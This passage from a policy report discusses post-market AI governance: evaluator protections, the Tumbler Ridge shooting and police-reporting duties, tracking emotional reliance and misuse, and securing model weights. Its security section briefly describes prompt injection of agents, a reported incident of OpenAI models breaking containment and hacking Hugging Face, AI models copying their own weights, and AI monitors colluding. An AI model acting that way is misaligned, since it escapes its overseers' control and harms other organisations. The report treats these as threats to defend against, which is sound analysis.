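Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. A developer therefore couldn't sue an evaluator or close its account over an embarrassing result. In return, evaluators must not deliberately:

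- disrupt the service without permission
- obtain or misuse confidential user data unlawfully
- use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety

They also can't use their findings to threaten anyone, and must follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Those six weeks should be enough to retrain a filter, but a developer could argue for longer when the flaw is in the model's weights.

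This protection is much stronger than the one in most developers' ordinary terms of service, but it seems to cover only evaluators the developer gives access to. A graduate student who finds the same flaw through a paid account may have no such protection. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals for "safe harbours" that would cover such testers too, and Abraham and Bucknall suggest much the same.

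The Code also lets the developer choose its evaluators and leaves "adequate" undefined. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the company under review picked the auditor, paid it, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication. The Code largely removes the veto and makes access free, but somebody still has to pay the evaluator's staff. Proposed remedies include pooled funding and a list of evaluators that a regulator manages and rotates. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power for this work, so the list might be short.

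### A user OpenAI had banned before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a staff member at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They had banned the account in June 2025 but hadn't referred it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the user's conversations had described gun violence and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

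The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company learned of her second account only after her name became public. Of the four steps, automated detection and human review both flagged her, but account linking failed and the threshold for telling the police was too high to cover her case.

OpenAI says it had loosened that threshold before it wrote to the minister. Its staff can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company found it today. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the minister said OpenAI would also recheck old cases under the new criteria, but the company didn't specifically confirm this.

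British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. No court has tested that claim. In a filing that became public on 7 December, OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures may help OpenAI show that the model behaved well. Repeated refusals could also serve as a signal for monitoring, since few users can have been refused so often, although some, such as persistent writers of horror fiction, might be harmless.

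The case is easy to misjudge in hindsight. The public knows about this account because its owner went on to kill people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned that June whose owners never hurt anyone, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent people OpenAI would have reported to the police under a lower threshold.

### Whether companies should have to tell the police

The lawsuits rely on an analogy with psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty.

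The case for a duty to report a threat is strongest once a reviewer has read the conversation and finds the threat credible. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, it may be the only one that knows, and a phone call takes almost no effort. Without a duty, the company also sets its own threshold for reporting, and a report could bring bad publicity that quietly banning the user would avoid.

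Much of the case against a duty is about scale. A therapist has met the patient, often many times, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a company has a few pages of text from each of millions of strangers. In the worked example, reporting every conversation still flagged after both automated checks would send the police about 100 harmless ones a day. Armed officers would go to some of those users' homes because of a short story.

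In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that a reporting duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Geist also warned that the duty would be hard to confine to chatbots, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and text messages. If the duty depended on what a company knew, however, a company could avoid it by reviewing fewer conversations. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that would have urged them to get help.

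Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make each year. OpenAI does some of this. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. It doesn't list how many users OpenAI reported to the police for planning violence, the figure most relevant to this debate.

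Canada's government has proposed something close to Geist's plan. Bill C-34, which is still before Parliament, would make companies describe any procedure they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that this requirement would not oblige them to report users. A new commission would also issue guidelines on when to notify the national police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

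Civil liberties advocates object even to this. Another section of the bill would require chatbots to refer people who express an intention to harm themselves or others to "crisis intervention services". The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* points out that the bill doesn't say how to choose a service, so the term could include the police.

A narrow duty would avoid the worst of these problems. It would apply only when a trained reviewer had concluded that a threat to life was serious and credible, and it wouldn't require companies to search for such threats. It might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge, because either OpenAI's reviewers didn't reach that conclusion or their managers overruled them. The duty would be enforceable only if companies recorded each case they escalated but didn't refer, with the evidence, the name of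 the person who decided and the reason.

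## Tracking changes in how society uses the model

Monitoring for misuse reveals little about most users, because they break no rules. But a model can become riskier when these people start using it for new purposes, even if its weights, filters and answers stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 1% of questions about medication doses wrongly. At release it receives 10,000 such questions a month, mostly from nurses who check the answers. Two years later it receives five million a month, many from parents who have no doctor to call. At the same error rate, the number of wrong answers has risen from 100 a month to 50,000, and users are less likely to catch them.

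### How different uses change the risk

People who treat a chatbot as a friend typically have long conversations with it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can be less reliable in such conversations.

How much a model's health or legal advice matters depends largely on whether the user has anyone else to ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some users told the model they were using it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

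Direct answers from a model may do an accountant no harm, but a student is supposed to be learning the skill that the model supplies. In a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who practised without it, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam where they couldn't use it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

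When people delegate work to an AI agent, the agent can mistakenly send a payment or delete a file before anyone checks its work. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

Political persuasion by a model becomes more dangerous as more people use it, because a slight slant can affect millions of voters at once. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

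### What developers have to notice

A material change in how a model is used or integrated can require an updated Model Report, so the Code also requires a baseline. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the report must describe how people have used the model, how the developer expects them to use it and how uncertain those expectations are. A reviewer can then compare the expected uses with the actual ones.

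Appendix 1 of the Code lists the number of business users and end-users as a possible source of systemic risk. It also names public mental health among the risks signatories must consider, but they must always assess large-scale manipulation. The Code's duties on political persuasion are therefore firmer than those on companionship.

A developer could argue that emotional reliance falls outside the Code. Under the same appendix, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people also become attached to much weaker chatbots. The best counterargument is that advanced models may hold more convincing conversations and remember more about the user. The text doesn't settle the question, so a signatory that leaves reliance out should at least record why.

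Company frameworks and American state laws focus mostly on catastrophes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition wouldn't cover a million people each becoming somewhat lonelier. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

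A company may still test for social harms outside its framework. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But promises made outside the framework are harder to enforce under SB 53.

### Measuring use

With Clio or a similar tool, a developer can count the conversations in each category, but the results depend heavily on the categories. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports figures from OpenAI's 2025 usage study, and *Claude for Affective Use* summarises an early study by Anthropic. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, which it says comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the *New York Times*.

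| Source | Conversations studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI study, 2025; The Nightly | ChatGPT | Relationships, feelings and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic study; *Claude for Affective Use* | 4.5 million on Claude | Interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 639,000 on Claude, from different users | Requests for advice on what to do in one's own life, including career and money | About 6% |
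| Internal OpenAI document; Faisal | ChatGPT, sample not reported | Life advice | About 15% |

These figures do not show growth from 2% to 15%. Nearly half of the ChatGPT conversations in the last row, or about 7% of all conversations, concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Relationship advice made up 12% of Anthropic's 6%, or 0.7%. The tenfold gap could be due to different users, different definitions or both.

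Trends are more reliable when a company uses the same method throughout. In OpenAI's 2025 study, information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, based on 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the company's published series to September 2026, but it leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it misses much of the work that people delegate.

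Surveys give much higher figures because they count people, so someone who sought comfort from AI twice in a year counts fully in a survey but barely appears in the logs. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before the experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

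Surveys can also reach groups that logs don't identify. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and argues that developers still test their models as if every user were a typical adult.

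Developers can also use classifiers to look for harm within a use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example because the model confirmed a delusion or wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

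Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would have been within one level on every case except the severe ones. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

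### How many people show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of three problems. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages |
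|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If each group of 1.2 million stayed the same share of users, it grew to about 1.35 million without any change in the model.

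OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them and used automated systems to estimate how often matching conversations occurred. Because of the base-rate problem, those systems also flag some healthy people, as the company acknowledges. The groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The suicide figure for messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the figure for users includes only explicit signs.

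These figures show how many people a bad answer could reach, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many such people among them.

### Whether chatbots make people dependent

Trials can test cause and effect by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open-weight model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

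At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But the warmer versions left people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Participants were growing more attached to the warmer versions while enjoying them less, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

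*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that points the other way. Among its 183 participants, those who chatted with an AI companion daily for 21 days ended up no lonelier than those who played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites other experiments in which companions temporarily reduced loneliness.

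Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, which the researchers corrected for statistically. They also couldn't rule out that people whose lives were getting worse had turned to the app. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, has the same problem. In its trial of nearly 1,000 people, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

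A month of conversation with a warm chatbot can increase attachment, but nobody has shown that it commonly causes lasting harm. This evidence justifies measuring reliance and avoiding designs that encourage it, but not keeping adults away from companion chatbots.

### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. In September it introduced parental controls and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. In February 2026 it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need support.

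In its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI also trained the model to encourage contact with other people. Automated graders scored its answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and the share that met OpenAI's standard rose from 50% to 97%. The company estimated that poor answers of this kind had fallen by about 80% in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared answers from GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement of 42%, and across the mental-health tests they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

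All these measurements concern the model's answers. OpenAI didn't report whether users became less reliant on the model or saw more of their friends, which were the aims of the changes.

Protections for younger users remain disputed. In *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, Tangermann (2026) judged from early impressions that OpenAI's new teen version of ChatGPT was unlikely to make a meaningful difference.

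### Laws on companion chatbots and minors

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators to publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could reflect greater distress, better detection or more users.

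SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and exempts products used only for purposes such as customer service. The law therefore probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. That coverage matters because Kirk and colleagues found that people who sought company or support from AI mostly used general-purpose products.

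Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025 because he thought it could end up banning minors from using these products altogether. State laws on AI companions may be safer from federal override than those on frontier models, because President Trump's December 2025 order told officials drafting a national standard to leave state child-safety laws alone.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots, The Nightly reported. The EU has no law specifically on them, but since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

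### Whether developers should watch lawful private use

Many people object that an adult's friendships, fantasies and decisions are none of a software company's business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar view in October 2025 when he announced a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025). A company that decides which attachments are healthy could easily impose its staff's idea of a good life. A housebound person may also have no human company for the chatbot to displace.

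Privacy makes the objection stronger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. One former member compared the work to reading people's diaries. If reviewers looked for loneliness as well as crime, they would read many more people's conversations.

Developers already influence private use through how they train their models. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that trains on those ratings may therefore make its model more flattering without intending to. Results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that such ratings also overstate how much people will like a warm model after a month.

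A developer can respond to what it learns about usage by changing the model, without restricting any user's account. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. It trained later models on invented examples of the same situations, and when giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

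This reply justifies measuring use in aggregate and changing the model's default behavior, but not banning adults for spending too much time with a chatbot or having staff read their conversations because they seem lonely. The case for stepping in is much stronger for children and for people in immediate danger. Automated classification also intrudes on users' privacy even if no human reads the results, so a developer should tell users about it, classify only a sample of conversations, and delete the individual labels once it has the totals.

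### A procedure for tracking use

A developer should start by recording in the Model Report how many people it expects to use the model for each sensitive purpose. It should track the number of people as well as the percentage of users. If 2% of 50 million users seek emotional support at release, and 5% of 80 million do so a year later, the share is two and a half times as large, but the number of people has quadrupled from one million to four million.

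The Code sets no numerical triggers for changes in use, so the thresholds below are illustrations that a developer could adjust to its own product. Several indicators come from Williams and Scurrell, including session length, how often users return, and how their contact with AI compares with their contact with people.

| Indicator | How often | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the model for emotional support, health, legal advice, schoolwork or politics | Monthly | The number doubles within six months or exceeds the forecast in the Model Report |
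| Users with signs of crisis or heavy reliance | Weekly | The number or share rises by a quarter in a month |
| Session length and return visits among the heaviest 1% of users | Monthly | Both rise for three months in a row |
| Estimated number of users under 18 | Monthly | Any sustained rise in a product designed for adults |
| Agent actions that no human approves, such as payments | Monthly | Customers begin using agents for a new kind of high-stakes action |
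| Users' contact with other people and access to professionals | Survey every six months | Contact or access falls among frequent users |

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer should first run the current classifier on an old sample of conversations, if its retention rules allowed it to keep one. If the figure for that sample is also higher than it was originally, the increase is probably due more to changes in the classifier than to changes in usage. If usage has changed, the developer should test the model on the new use within about a month, in long conversations and with people who know the field, such as clinicians for mental health and teachers for schoolwork.

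The developer should then multiply the failure rate it finds by the number of people affected. If the result undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, the Code requires an updated Model Report. If it doesn't, the developer should still record the result and the name of the person who decided no update was necessary. The developer shouldn't wait for this process before responding to a rise in signs of crisis, because it can add a crisis referral or limit a feature the same day.

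Outsiders should be able to check some of this work. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which METR and a laboratory at the University of Oxford wrote fixed questions for Claude to answer about a sample of conversations. A developer could let outside researchers ask the same questions every six months, so that they too can judge whether use has changed.

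## Keeping the model secure until it is deleted or published

Filters, logs and bans work only while a model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND explained that weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. It cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

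### Weights, services and agents

A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been stolen or published. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They can fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and may show up in network traffic. Few employees need to read them in full. The know-how behind a model is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

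The service that customers use holds their conversations, files and payment details. Its answers also reveal something about the model, and a competitor can use them to train a cheaper one. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's process for condensing long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made such copying cheaper without access to the weights.

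An agent may hold passwords, read email and run programs for its user. An attacker can exploit that access by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. An agent can also break into systems itself. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI models broke containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Commitment 6 of the Code deals mainly with model weights. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure adequately against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The commitment has no separate rules for customers' data, and its rules on agents are mostly meant to stop a model from copying itself or sabotaging the developer's work.

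### When the duty ends

Signatories must secure a model until its weights are available for anyone to download or the developer has securely deleted them. Withdrawing a model from sale ends post-market monitoring but not this duty. A developer that retires a model in 2027 but keeps the weights in an archive must continue to secure them.

Deleting a model securely means finding every copy, including backups and any copies held by cloud platforms or outside evaluators. The Code's glossary doesn't define secure deletion. A developer can make a good case that it has complied if it kept a register of all copies and then erased each one or destroyed the only keys that could decrypt it.

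A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if at least one open-weight model is more capable, since a thief could download that model instead. A model that once led the field can become exempt years after release, when open-weight models overtake it.

The Code doesn't say which capabilities count in this comparison. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at law and mathematics but better at designing proteins. A developer that compared average scores could stop protecting the closed model, even though a bioterrorist would want its protein design ability. The Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, so the developer should compare the dangerous capabilities one by one. It should also compare each version separately, as the glossary requires for this rule, so the version on sale could be exempt while a more capable internal version is not.

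### The attackers a developer must plan for

Each signatory writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its defences should stop. At a minimum, the goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

The Code defines the non-state attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but has no access to the developer's systems.

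Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. The Code also counts accidental leaks as insider threats. It gives no budget or headcount for insiders, which makes this part of a Security Goal harder to check.

The Code doesn't list foreign states among the attackers that every security goal must cover. A leading developer would struggle to argue that no intelligence service is interested in its models, but it could still set a modest target for resisting one.

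### The main controls and when they apply

Appendix 4 of the Code lists controls in five groups:

1. **General security:** multi-factor login, networks that check every request wherever it comes from, filters for phishing emails, rules on portable drives, and regular software updates.
2. **Stored and running weights:** a register of every device that holds them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, strong encryption, restricted data centres and, where appropriate, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model runs.
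3. **Software that can reach the weights:** access only for authorised people and programs, security reviews of the code, and limits on how fast data can leave.
4. **Insiders:** background checks, staff training, sandboxes that isolate models from other systems, and checks for tampering with training data.
5. **Assurance:** simulated attacks, bug bounties, integrity tests for staff, intrusion detection, a response team and outside reviews.

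The second and third groups apply to "unreleased" weights. The term most naturally means weights that the public can't download, so it includes the weights of a chatbot sold to the public.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are so large. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection, but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives a security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be very effective and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt the service.

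A popular chatbot sends out too much text for a limit on the whole service's output to protect the model's weights. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If the answers averaged 1,000 characters, they would total about 18 terabytes, so a weekly limit high enough to allow them would be large enough for nine copies of a two-terabyte model. The limit therefore has to apply to the individual machines that hold the weights.

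Signatories can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the choice in the Model Report. They can also phase controls in as a model's capabilities grow. A developer might register and encrypt its weights from the start of training, give fewer staff direct access when the model reaches a cyber tier, and introduce confidential computing before the next tier. RAND warned that some of the strongest measures could take years to put in place. A developer that waits until a model reaches the tier that needs them will be too late. This is one reason the Code requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach each tier.

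### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then described five security levels (SL), each adding to the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
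| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Data limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors | 4 |
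| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a fully isolated network except when serving customers | 8 |

The outside attacker in the Code closely resembles the one in RAND's third category, so a developer aiming only for the Code's minimum would need roughly SL3. The attacker at SL5 has about 1,000 people working for years and up to $1 billion, which is a hundred times the staff and a thousand times the money of the third-category attacker.

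RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details at SL3 and about basic questions at higher levels.

Developers tend to describe their own security more loosely. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its models to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In 2025 xAI said its standards were sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its framework and recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but these recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels.

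*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay by an outside author, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 but credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, whereas SL4 would require hardware limits.

SL4 appears in Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi noted, but among the recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, so the company hasn't promised to meet SL4.

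### Security from day to day

Staff access is one of the most disputed parts of weight security. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can narrow the disagreement by letting researchers run and study a model through an interface that doesn't expose the raw weights.

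Signatories of the Code must check access rights at least every six months. If this is the only check, an employee who changes teams in January could keep access until July. A careful developer would remove access on the day someone changes jobs and use the six-monthly review to catch mistakes.

Logs help only if someone examines them. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. This could catch patterns that people wouldn't have time to find, though it would somewhat reduce employees' privacy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that when companies use AI to assess their internal models, the models might collude, so people should also check a sample of the records.

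The Code calls for regular software updates and a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws, but it sets no deadline for fixing them. A developer could set its own, such as two days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A reviewer could then compare the date of each report with the date of the repair.

The Code is weak on outside review. Signatories need independent security reviews only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", and they judge that themselves. They must include any available review reports in their Model Reports, as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office can at least see when there are none. RAND would make outside reviews mandatory at SL2, and at SL3 would add a well-funded elite team with access to the system's design and code. California's SB 53 requires less than the Code. Large developers must describe in their public frameworks how they secure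 unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard.

### The UK code, the ETSI standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems generally, including ones far behind the frontier. It deals with several threats to services and agents that Commitment 6 barely addresses, such as poisoned data and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The code is voluntary, and the government wrote it partly as the basis for an international standard.

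ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the UK code in April 2025 and later turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both keep the code's thirteen principles and five phases.

| Phase | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff on threats to AI, assess those threats, plan for security from the start, and make human oversight possible |
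| Development | Keep an inventory of models and data, control access, check suppliers, document data and prompts, publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and test before release |
| Deployment | Tell users how the system will use their data and how to use it safely, and help them after a security incident |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates, test a major update as if it were a new model, and log and monitor the system's behaviour |
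| End of life | Dispose of models and training data securely when closing a system or transferring it to a new owner |

The rule on major updates is useful because it applies whether or not the developer thinks the risk has changed. But the standard has no equivalent of RAND's levels, so a small firm with a customer-service bot and a developer whose model can find flaws in power grids would both follow the same thirteen principles.

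The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. The act, as adopted in 2024, has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Their other duties, such as designing products securely and providing security updates, begin on 11 December 2027.

The act will apply to a phone app, a talking toy or a coding agent that customers install. A model that customers reach only through a website or an API is normally a service and falls outside the act. But if an app needs a model on its maker's servers for one of its functions, the act treats that remote processing as part of the product. The same model could therefore be covered when it powers the developer's phone app but not when another company buys access through the API.

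### Three recent failures

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. The entries began on 6 January and Wiz announced its discovery on 29 January, so the database may have been open for about three weeks. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz warned the company.

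*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the planned announcement. Anthropic then accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The essay doesn't give a detection time for any of the three lapses or mention theft of the weights.

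Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, was breached twice in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took billing information and credentials that let people and programs into other systems. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used it to reach the company's development machines. They accessed internal data, payment histories and datasets. Notion, a Fireworks customer, then had to announce that some of its own customers were affected.

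Companies should publish the date a breach began and the date they discovered it, where they can establish both. The interval shows how long the intruders were inside undetected, and it is one of the few measures of security that outsiders can compare.

These failures came about through an open database, a publishing mistake, a contractor and a supplier, and none seems to have required the skill of a foreign intelligence service. They fit RAND's warning that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. They also show a drawback of restricted releases. Giving a model to 50 organisations keeps it from the public, but each organisation and its contractors give attackers another way to reach it.

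### Whether a determined state can be kept out

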